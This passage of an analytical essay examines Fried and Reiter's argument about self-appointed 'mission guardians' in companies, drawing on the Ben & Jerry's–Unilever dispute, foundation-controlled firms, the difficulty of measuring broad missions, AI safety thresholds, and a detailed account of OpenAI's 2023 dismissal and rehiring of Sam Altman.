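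Later that month three new independent directors joined the board, with experience in fields including civil rights, economic equity and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Cohen was not reassured, and said the question was whether the company would "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). In September Magnum, a party to the continuing dispute, accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory behaviour as chair (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*).

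By October the founders of Ben & Jerry's were considering moving the company into an employee stock-ownership plan, which would give ordinary staff shares. Magnum would have to agree, and it says the brand is not for sale, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*.

These events cast doubt on whether the directors were ever fully insulated. Fried and Reiter anticipate this objection and reply that the legality of the term limits is disputed, and that for more than four years all parties, including Unilever, behaved as if nobody could remove the directors. That is a fair answer for the period when most of the damage occurred. But the August ruling suggests that the directors' protection was weaker than it looked. If guardians cannot go to court on the company's behalf, their independence may last only as long as the owner respects it.

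### Why foundation-controlled companies avoid the conflict

Guardians or similar bodies have controlled some large companies for decades without a crisis like this one. Fried and Reiter argue that these companies do not disprove their case, because none of them has both outside investors and a mission that conflicts with those investors' interests.

Hershey and Novo Nordisk have outside investors, but the bodies that control them need the profits too. Hershey's controlling trust holds about 80% of the votes, and its trustees would breach their duty to the school it supports if they appointed directors who neglected profit. Hershey is also an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its directors must put stockholders first. The trustees' interests may still differ from other investors' in smaller ways, since directors tend to follow the preferences of whoever controls the trust.

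The Novo Nordisk Foundation has four purposes. One is to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, which Fried and Reiter think it achieves simply by keeping control and deterring takeovers. The other three are to support medical research, diabetes work in Danish hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes, all of which require money from the company. Danish law also appears to limit how far directors can sacrifice the company's value to benefit outsiders.

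Bosch, the German engineering group, and Patagonia, the outdoor-clothing company, avoid the conflict because they have no outside investors. A charitable foundation holds about 94% of Bosch's equity but has no control. A separate industrial trust holds 93% of the votes, and the founder's descendants hold the rest. In 2022, Patagonia's founding family gave all the voting shares to a purpose trust and all the other shares to a nonprofit. If Patagonia's trustees give up profit for the environment, the nonprofit receives less money, but no investor loses savings or has a reason to fight them.

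This comparison supports part of Fried and Reiter's argument. It suggests that self-appointed trustees can run large businesses for a long time, and that trouble comes from combining them with investors who want something different. It does not show that the combination must fail, because we cannot learn how often it works from companies that avoided it.

### How much can Ben & Jerry's prove?

Of the three companies in Fried and Reiter's sample, only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had fully insulated guardians, and both had a public crisis. That record is striking, but two companies are a very small sample. If each had a 50% chance of a crisis, both would have one a quarter of the time. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years before its crisis, while OpenAI's came about four years after it first took investors' money. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under directors chosen by people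 with money at stake, but they do not measure how often ordinary boards cause comparable damage. They also say that such arrangements might work indefinitely.

Their estimate of the harm to investors is also uncertain. The fall in Unilever's value was about 30 times the reported price of Ben & Jerry's in 2000. A boycott of one brand could have spread to Unilever's others, but Unilever also published disappointing results at about the same time. Fried and Reiter mention those results, and Business Insider, which they cite for the 6% fall, blamed rising commodity prices in its headline. The sales by state pension funds do not explain much of the drop either. New York's $111m stake was less than 0.1% of a company worth about $150bn, and the state announced its sale in October, three months after the fall. Jope's departure also had other possible causes, since it followed a failed attempt to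 buy the consumer-health business of GSK, the British drug company. The lawsuits, the investigations and the years of management time are easier to attribute to the directors' decision, but nobody has put a reliable figure on them.

The two sides also disagree about who broke the agreement. Fried and Reiter say that the historical mission focused exclusively on matters such as sustainability and philanthropy, and that the directors went beyond it by taking a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They note that Ben & Jerry's had sold ice cream in Israel for decades and had agreed in 2000 to help Unilever obtain the right to do business there. But the articles they quote also commit the company to trying to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities". And a flavour supporting Obama's presidency was partisan but caused no public fight with Unilever.

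If the directors are right that the 2022 transfer was a breach, the mission suffered partly because the owner broke a promise. That would be an argument for giving guardians stronger rights, which is the opposite of the lesson Fried and Reiter draw. The first lawsuit was settled, so no court gave a final answer. The paper discloses that Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses, but not which dispute or for which side. Its account of the contracts relies largely on documents that other scholars can check, but its judgement of the directors' motives deserves more caution.

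Some of the damage may have come from divided control rather than a lack of accountability. The board could end a licence but could not control the company's announcement of the decision, and Unilever could make the decision irrelevant by transferring the business. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026) concludes that companies should define clearly who has authority over what and how they will handle disagreements. Clearer rules might have prevented the contradictory statements of July 2021, but they would not have removed the disagreement over Israel. Guardians with complete control could also have done Unilever more harm. OpenAI's directors had that control in 2023 and, by Fried and Reiter's account, put investors in far greater danger.

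Not all investors see guardians as a threat. *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (BakeryandSnacks, 2026) reports that a group of Magnum's shareholders has asked how the company will preserve the independence of Ben & Jerry's board, because they fear the conflict could reduce the brand's value. A reputation for principle can help sell ice cream, and an independent board makes that reputation more believable. An AI company might benefit in the same way if customers trust it more because its guardians can overrule its investors.

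The cases differ most in what happens if guardians do nothing. A passive board at an AI developer might allow a catastrophe, whereas one at Ben & Jerry's would have left a licensee selling ice cream. In the earlier example, blocking the dangerous release was worth $80bn to society on average, so guardians who did it once could make eight mistakes costing investors $10bn each before society was worse off. But this calculation assumes that their mistakes cost only money. In a case of double trouble at an AI company, the guardians would also have made AI more dangerous, and a small increase in the chance of a $10tn disaster could outweigh everything they had achieved. Higher stakes therefore strengthen the case for having guardians but also make their mistakes more harmful.

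Fried and Reiter write that they do not know whether it is socially desirable for OpenAI to have fully insulated guardians, who might do too little, too much or, with luck, the right amount. They are firmer in warning investors that buying shares in such a company is risky.

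## What changes when a mission is broad, contested or hard to measure?

Fried and Reiter accuse the Ben & Jerry's directors of stretching a mission that listed eleven priorities. OpenAI's mission is a single sentence about all of humanity, and Anthropic's is about as short. Missions like these can be hard to apply. A broad mission permits many different actions, reasonable people interpret a contested one differently, and an unmeasurable one provides no test of success.

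A mission can be broad, contested or hard to measure without being all three. A road-safety charity has a broad mission because it can lobby, teach or build crossings, but anyone can count road deaths. Members of a school board can measure both exam results and pupils' happiness and still disagree about which makes a good education. A team that guards against an accidental nuclear launch has a narrow mission that nobody disputes, but a year without a launch is weak evidence that the team is doing its job well.

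A broad mission mainly weakens oversight. If it permits a dozen actions, managers can choose the one that suits them, and an overseer cannot call that a breach. Managers also have little reason to look for the best option. When they disagree, the mission does not settle the argument, so the side with more votes decides.

A contested mission makes disputes more bitter, because each side believes the other has betrayed the company's purpose. Overseers must choose an interpretation of the mission before they can judge anyone. Ambitious employees have a reason to adopt their superiors' interpretation, and overseers who pick their own successors can pick people who share theirs.

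If nobody can measure success, a company cannot pay people for achieving it and has trouble learning from mistakes. Overseers tend to check procedure instead, such as whether directors read the safety report before they voted. Disputes can last for years because no result proves either side wrong.

### The economics of goals that nobody can measure

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the effect on incentives in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their examples is a teacher whose pupils' exam results measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. In a simple version of their model, the teacher divides effort between a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured one, t₂, and chooses both to maximise

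b × t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂),

where b is the bonus for each unit of measured work and C is the personal cost of the total effort. Moving one unit of effort from the unmeasured task to the measured one earns the teacher b and costs nothing extra. Any bonus above zero therefore drives t₂ to zero. If the school needs both kinds of work, it does better to pay a fixed salary, provided that the teacher will do some work without a bonus.

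An AI company can measure its daily revenue but not the catastrophes it has prevented. Shares reward the work that brings in revenue, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that employees and large suppliers push AI developers towards profit because they have a stake in future profits. Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning supports giving the mission's guardians no shares, but the company then depends on the guardians' own commitment to the mission.

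Michael Jensen argued in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001) that managers should have a single goal, because nobody can maximise two things at once unless they always rise and fall together. A manager told to increase both profit and market share has no rule to follow when a price cut would raise one and lower the other, and nobody can hold that manager to account for the choice. Jensen chose the company's long-run value as the goal. But he left harm to outsiders largely to governments, and preventing such harm is the main reason AI companies have guardians.

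Jean Tirole was more sympathetic to the idea that managers should consider everyone they affect. But in *Corporate Governance* (2001) he pointed out that no market price or set of accounts measures their combined welfare, so a manager can defend almost any decision by naming someone who benefits. A manager who wants to run a bigger company can say that an overpriced acquisition saved a few jobs, and one who gives his brother-in-law a contract can cite the supplier's environmental record.

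In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita raise similar doubts about companies that promise to serve society. They expect directors to keep favouring the shareholders who elect them, whatever the company promises. They also argue that a duty to serve everyone makes a company's leaders less accountable to anyone. Appointing guardians may stop the favouritism, but it reduces accountability further if nobody can remove the guardians.

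One response is to replace a vague purpose with targets. In *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* (2025), Marquis, a management professor at Cambridge, complains that vague missions can justify almost any course of action. He wants PBCs to adopt specific, measurable goals with deadlines and to tie bonuses to them. His examples for an AI developer include safer models, less biased output and a smaller carbon footprint. Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests that such bonuses could lead managers to cut carbon emissions and neglect the risk of a catastrophe, because emissions are much easier to measure. Publishing the targets without tying pay to them would give outsiders more information about the company with less of this distortion.

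### Is profit any clearer?

Even a company's recent profit can be hard to measure. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693m, according to the Los Angeles Times. Under standard accounting rules, it lost $80.7bn, of which $72.4bn came from the accounting treatment of convertible notes. Thezvi reports positive cash flow of $3.9bn for the same six months and calls the company profitable.

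Long-run profit is even more uncertain. The Los Angeles Times puts Anthropic's commitments to buy chips and data-centre capacity at roughly $500bn, and some run for ten years. Shareholders will not know for a long time whether those contracts were wise. In the meantime, managers can defend almost any expense as an investment in the future, much as the managers Tirole describes defend theirs by pointing to jobs or the environment.

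A business plan eventually brings in cash or fails to, and investors who dislike the plan can sell their shares. A price can also settle an argument that a broad purpose would leave open. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, as Boston 25 News reports. Musk offered so much more than the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public interest against the price, but they would have had no comparable figure for the public interest.

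Other institutions manage with broad purposes that they cannot reduce to one number. Family courts decide what is in a child's best interests, American broadcasting regulators serve the "public interest", and charities relieve poverty. Other checks constrain them. Judges publish reasons, follow earlier decisions and face appeals. Legislatures can change a regulator's powers, courts can overturn its decisions, and attorneys general can sue a charity's directors.

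This reply shows that a broad mission can work if others can challenge the people who interpret it. Those who guard AI companies' missions face fewer such challenges. State attorneys general oversee OpenAI's nonprofit. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that, according to Anthropic's lawyers, the parties authorised to sue Anthropic's trustees are the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of stockholders. The company or its stockholders might sue a trustee who sacrificed too much profit, but they have little reason to sue one who allowed a dangerous and profitable release. Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report on their public benefit every two years, but Marquis points out that they do not have to publish the report or have anyone independent assess their performance.

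### The missions, word for word

American nonprofits describe their mission in their annual tax returns, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024. In a separate post, Willison (2026) examines the certificates that Anthropic filed in Delaware.

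| Company | Year of document | Wording or change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2016 | Aims to "benefit humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; wants to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly |
| OpenAI | 2018 | Drops the passage about sharing its plans |
| OpenAI | 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| OpenAI | 2021 | Undertakes to develop and deploy safe AI itself, instead of helping the world to build it |
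| OpenAI | 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Cuts the statement to one aim: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Will responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" |
| Anthropic | Later certificates, to 2024 | Replaces that phrase with "the long term benefit of humanity" |

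The 2024 change attracted attention because it removed every reference to safety. Willison's comparison shows that only the 2022 and 2023 returns had contained the word "safely", not all the earlier ones as Fortune (2026) reported, although those before 2022 also mentioned safe AI. OpenAI had used almost the same words as the shorter sentence in its 2018 Charter, so the edit is weak evidence that the company changed its aims in 2024. But it did remove two commitments that critics could have quoted against the company.

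OpenAI Group PBC's rules still address safety. Under its charter, which Fried and Reiter quote, the company "may" support the safe development of AI, and directors "must solely consider the Mission" on safety and security issues. The second rule is unusually strict because it excludes profit. But the mission itself does not mention safety, so a director who sincerely believes that faster progress benefits all of humanity could follow the rule and vote for a risky release.

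In its S-1, Anthropic states its current purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". This describes an activity, whereas OpenAI's mission describes a result, which OpenAI could pursue by helping another developer or by building nothing. A board that wanted to stop developing AI permanently would therefore find that decision harder to reconcile with Anthropic's purpose than with OpenAI's mission. The word "responsible" limits how Anthropic may develop AI, but the purpose does not define the word.

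In November 2026, days before Anthropic's listing, experts said its governance arrangements gave it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it was benefiting society, according to Boston 25 News. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expected the real test would come when public benefit became costly. She also worried that people in Silicon Valley are so convinced they are doing good that they might not ask the right questions about how to measure it. Gadinis was more hopeful about disclosure, because Anthropic will have to answer more questions as a listed company, and he thought this could be as powerful as the mechanisms in its corporate structure.

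### One model, three defensible decisions

Suppose a company has trained a model that can find about 1,000 serious flaws in software used by hospitals, banks and power companies. Programmers could use it to repair the flaws, and criminals could use it to exploit them. The board has three options:

- **General release.** Everyone gets the model now, and programmers race criminals to all 1,000 flaws.
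- **Restricted access.** Only the largest software makers get it. They repair 600 flaws, but the other 400 remain open to criminals who have a leaked copy or a rival's model.
- **Delay.** Engineers spend three months building safeguards against criminal use. In the meantime, criminals can look for all 1,000 flaws with other tools. Programmers then repair whatever is left.

Three directors want criminals to exploit as few flaws as possible, but they make different assumptions. The table gives the number of flaws each expects criminals to exploit. The figures are invented.

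| What the director believes | General release | Restricted access | Delay | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers repair flaws quickly, and rivals will soon have a similar model | 10% of 1,000 = 100 | 50% of 400 = 200 | 30% of 1,000 = 300 | General release |
| Programmers are slow, but the chosen companies can keep the model secure | 40% of 1,000 = 400 | 25% of 400 = 100 | 20% of 1,000 = 200 | Restricted access |
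| Programmers are slow, the model would leak, and rivals are far behind | 40% of 1,000 = 400 | 50% of 400 = 200 | 5% of 1,000 = 50 | Delay |

Each director could defend the decision under either company's mission. General release fits "all of humanity" because it helps small hospitals and volunteer programmers who would never be on a list of chosen companies. Restricted access looks like responsible development, and delay puts the long term ahead of a quick sale.

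The result would not settle the argument either. If the board chose general release and criminals exploited 250 flaws, that would be worse than the first director expected and better than the other two feared. Nobody would find out how many flaws criminals would have exploited if the board had restricted access or delayed the release.

Even if the directors agreed on every figure in the table, they could disagree about what counts as a benefit. One might care more about a single flaw in a hospital's systems than about ten in online shops. Another might object to giving companies in rich countries a head start. A third might argue that the revenue from a general release would pay for safety research whose benefits would outweigh the damage.

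General release would probably also earn the most money, so a board that cared only about profit could choose it and give the same reasons as a sincere board. OpenAI's rule against considering profit on safety issues would still allow the release, as long as the directors didn't give money as their reason. A series of decisions is better evidence of a board's motives than a single decision. If the directors always conclude that the most profitable option benefits humanity most, outsiders have good reason to be suspicious.

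### Can safety thresholds replace the mission?

AI developers have tried to make part of this judgement measurable by setting capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a company defines in advance, along with the safeguards it will apply to any model that reaches it. Companies publish their thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, set a "High" threshold for hacking that covers models able to automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real attacks. OpenAI promised not to release such a model without sufficient safeguards. The model in the example would probably reach that threshold.

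With a written rule, the directors would not have to debate whether the model was dangerous enough to need safeguards, because the company would have answered that question before it knew how much money was at stake. An employee who objected to a hasty release could cite the rule, and outside testers could check the company's results.

But even with the threshold, the board would have to decide whether to restrict access or delay, and whether its safeguards were good enough. A model may also do badly on a test because the testers gave it poor tools, so a low score is less conclusive than a high one. Thresholds cover only the dangers that someone thought to list, and Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests that staff will concentrate on those. Thresholds also measure danger but not benefit, so a company could satisfy its framework by delaying the model while criminals broke into hospitals that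 could have used it to protect themselves.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California seem to have recognised that risk thresholds are incomplete. According to Fried and Reiter, they required OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to have the authority to halt a release even if the company's thresholds would allow it. The committee can therefore respond to a danger the thresholds don't cover, but it must then rely on its own judgement of what the mission requires.

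A company can also change its thresholds. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and said it would acknowledge the change publicly. Anthropic rewrote its own policy in 2026. Some revision is reasonable, since early thresholds were partly guesswork and tests go out of date. Outsiders can judge a revision partly by its timing. A company that relaxes a rule long before any model approaches the threshold may be fixing a mistake, but one that does so just after a valuable model has crossed the threshold deserves much less trust.

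The companies' missions are harder to measure than their thresholds, but also harder to change. The OpenAI Foundation can veto changes to the company's stated public benefit. According to KSL, Anthropic's directors would have to follow its public benefit provisions even if the trust's special share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission.

A company will be most tempted to relax a threshold when it needs the money. Sharma (2026) observes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the filing shows who can pause a release, and advises investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

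## What did OpenAI's attempt to dismiss its chief executive in 2023 show?

The four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 explained so little at the time that people drew opposite lessons from the dismissal. A law firm has since reviewed the decision, and in 2026 several of those involved testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk lost, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the testimony gives much more detail about the directors' reasons.

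### The 2019 structure

When OpenAI (2019) moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary, it called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and the nonprofit would own anything above that. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples.

The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and chose its own members, so investors could not vote for directors. Microsoft came to own 49% of the company and committed up to $13bn, but had no board seat. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's Charter came first, even at the expense of their stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Fried and Reiter find no legal duty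 that would have stopped the directors from harming investors.

The board had eight members in March 2019 and six in November 2023. Three of the eight had left, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, had joined. The other five were Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

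The departures made the dismissal possible. In pretrial testimony under oath in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

### Five days in November

At noon on Friday 17 November, Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. OpenAI (2023) said publicly that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft found out only minutes before the public did.

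The directors had also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned that day. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that three senior researchers were leaving too, including Aleksander Madry, whose team evaluated potential risks from AI.

Microsoft publicly reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI while privately pressing for Altman's return. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, led other investors in a similar campaign. Employees also had money at stake, because Thrive was about to lead a purchase of their shares that reportedly valued OpenAI at about $86bn.

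Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". A director, whom Sutskever later identified as Toner, replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. Sutskever recalled that she had put it even more directly.

That weekend the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put those leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. In a public reply quoted by Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied arranging the call and disputed his account of the other directors' views. Both companies soon dropped the idea because, according to Sutskever, Anthropic had raised practical obstacles.

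Fortune (2023) reported that by Sunday Murati was trying to rehire Altman. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the livestreaming site Twitch. In a memo to staff, the four directors called the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman, Brockman and their colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team.

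On Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Sutskever told the jury in 2026 that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

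The directors agreed on Tuesday 21 November to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a director. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman said the company had not lost a single employee or customer. He did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

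### Was the reason candour or safety?

The former directors have kept to the reason they gave on the first day. Toner testified that the dismissal resulted from a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than from any single incident. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she also cited complaints from two of his senior managers and his "manipulation of board processes". She said she first learned of ChatGPT's release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it.

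McCauley testified about concerns that Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She complained, among other things, that he had misled another director about whether she wanted Toner off the board. Altman told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive anyone, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

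The law firm WilmerHale examined the dismissal for the new board, reviewing more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people, including former directors. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the directors had acted because of a loss of trust, not out of concern about product safety, security, finances or the pace of development. It also found that their public statement had described their reasons accurately.

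This evidence is strong but not conclusive. The review was overseen by Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes, so outsiders cannot check the summary against it.

Some of the testimony links candour to safety. Sutskever had compiled a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. At the trial he called this conduct "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Sutskever's memo contained what appears to be the same complaint, about GPT-4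 Turbo, but he admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board.

Fried and Reiter, relying largely on press reports, believe the board dismissed Altman at least partly because he released products too hastily. WilmerHale's findings contradict them on the pace of development. But distrust of Altman and concern about safety overlap, because part-time directors depend on the chief executive to tell them what the company is building and how it has tested it. If they cannot believe him, they cannot oversee safety, even if every current product is harmless. The evidence fits a dismissal over trust, which mattered more because of the board's safety role. Nobody has shown that a particular dangerous model prompted the dismissal.

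### Did the guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians with nothing at stake may take reckless risks, and the directors' conduct over the weekend after Altman's dismissal fits their theory. The independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI. They kept Altman out even after executives and investors had warned them of the danger, and one of them said that the company's destruction could serve its purpose.

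Her remark was less extraordinary at OpenAI than it would have been elsewhere. In 2019 the company had said that its Charter's promise to help a like-minded rival could mean merging with one, even if investors received nothing. The call with Anthropic was about roughly this kind of merger. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve the mission, but that in November 2023 it "definitely" would not have.

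The theory explains the original decision less convincingly. WilmerHale found that the directors expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". So the directors misjudged the risk on Friday rather than knowingly accepting it.

The directors also gave in on Tuesday, although investors had no legal power to remove them. If they had been indifferent to the company's survival, they could have stayed on the board and let the staff leave. The episode frightened investors more than it harmed them in the long run. Ortutay and O'Brien put OpenAI's value at $852bn in May 2026.

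### Did the board have any real power?

Altman's return suggests that a board cannot enforce a decision if the staff and the main investor reject it, whatever its legal powers. The nonprofit controlled the company but could not make anyone work there. Once Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, employees could threaten to leave together and continue their research there. If everyone who signed the letter threatening to leave had gone, the directors would have controlled a company with about 70 staff.

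Microsoft may also have influenced the choice of new directors. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial* reports that Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about his conditions for returning, which included replacing the board and vetting a new one with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. If that is right, an investor with no vote helped select directors who were supposed to be independent of investors.

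The staff letter is harder to interpret than its 91% support suggests. The pending share sale gave many employees a financial reason to sign, but some had other reasons. According to an account on Sarkari Forms, safety researcher Rosie Campbell told the jury that she had signed because she feared everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought was even less likely to be devoted to safety. She and Sutskever both wanted to save OpenAI, and they could want that without trusting Altman.

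The board still had some power. The directors removed Altman, and he could return as chief executive only with their agreement. The settlement kept D'Angelo on the board, left Altman and Brockman off it for the time being, and included an independent review. The staff also sided with Altman after the directors had barely explained their decision. The directors might have lost even with a good explanation, but one failure doesn't show that employees would always side with the chief executive.

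### Was a defensible decision badly carried out?

Later scrutiny has been largely consistent with the view that the complaints about Altman were sound and that the directors failed because of their own mistakes. Besides the three former directors, Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but it also found that the directors had rushed the decision, given key stakeholders no notice, made no full inquiry and never let Altman answer their concerns.

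Sutskever agreed that the process was "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had been considering Altman's removal for a year, yet most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. The memo named people who could confirm its stories, but he did not interview them himself and couldn't recall the directors discussing whether to do so. He also included a damaging account of Altman's previous job that Murati had heard from another executive, without checking it with that executive. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

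Much of what Sutskever told the other directors had come from Murati, so the four witnesses are not four independent sources. The directors made her interim chief executive without securing her support for the dismissal, and within two days she was trying to reverse it.

This explanation accounts for more of the evidence than the others, but it doesn't show that a more careful process would have produced a lasting dismissal. WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", so a full inquiry might have ended in a warning. Some of the secrecy was also deliberate. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". Consulting Microsoft first would have given it more time to organise resistance.

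### Was this ordinary board work?

Boards chosen by investors also dismiss chief executives they no longer trust. If OpenAI's directors were doing the same, we can learn little from the episode about guardians in particular. We would then expect the directors' reasons to be ones any board could give, and Friday's announcement and WilmerHale's findings largely fit this. The complaints about withheld information, hostile management and undisclosed conflicts of interest would also worry directors at a bank or a carmaker.

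An ordinary board would probably have treated investors differently, however. If a 49% shareholder could have helped to vote the directors out, they would have had good reason to consult it, or at least to prepare an explanation. OpenAI's directors did not need Microsoft's votes and gave it a few minutes' notice. After the backlash began, they did two things that few directors who answered to shareholders would have done. They defended their decision by appealing to the mission, and they discussed a merger with a competitor.

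Friday's events therefore resemble a common boardroom dispute that was handled hastily. The directors' independence from investors mattered more over the weekend, when it allowed them to resist those who wanted Altman back. Fried and Reiter may well be right that directors accountable to investors would not have let the crisis go so far, but such a board could also have lost trust in Altman and dismissed him.

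### Was the mission set back?

Fried and Reiter consider the episode doubly troubling because Altman stayed while the researchers reputed to care most about safety left. Sutskever resigned in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with him, resigned the same month and wrote on X that safety had taken second place to products. Also that month, Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* about the loss of "senior safety-focused talent" since Altman's return. Murati left later and now runs Thinking Machines Lab. Campbell testified that OpenAI had eliminated both of its long-term safety teams, and that about half of her own team left rather than take other jobs at the company.

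These losses probably weakened safety work at OpenAI, but the dismissal may not have caused them. The conflict was older than the crisis, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI years before it. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He had some incentive to be tactful, since he still held a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7bn, according to ABC7 News. Leike's complaint about products was about a gradual drift, which might have driven him out even if the directors had never moved against Altman.

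Researchers who leave OpenAI can also continue their safety work elsewhere. OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, so their departure harms the mission only if they achieve less in their new jobs or if their new companies make competition more dangerous, and nobody has measured either effect.

The attempt damaged the board, which lost three of the four directors who had been willing to dismiss Altman. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) judged that a repeat was possible in theory but extremely unlikely, because the nonprofit's board was by then "much more tightly under his control". However, the new board strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline could give directors information that the chief executive has not passed on, which Toner and McCauley say they lacked.

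If the directors had waited, they might have lost their chance to remove Altman. Toner had published a paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's, and Sutskever testified that he discussed her removal from the board with Altman and at one point supported it. If an ally of Altman had replaced her, the six directors could have split three to three.

It is equally uncertain what would have happened if the directors had refused to take Altman back. Some of the 700 employees who signed the letter might have stayed, since signing is easier than resigning. But if most had gone to Microsoft, they would have taken their knowledge of how to build advanced AI to a company with no directors charged with protecting a mission. OpenAI could then have collapsed without slowing the development of the technology its directors were worried about.

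## What can OpenAI's guardians do since the 2025 restructuring?

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. A public benefit corporation would run the company, while the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a different restructuring, which kept the nonprofit in control but narrowed its powers.

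### Why OpenAI could not discard its guardians

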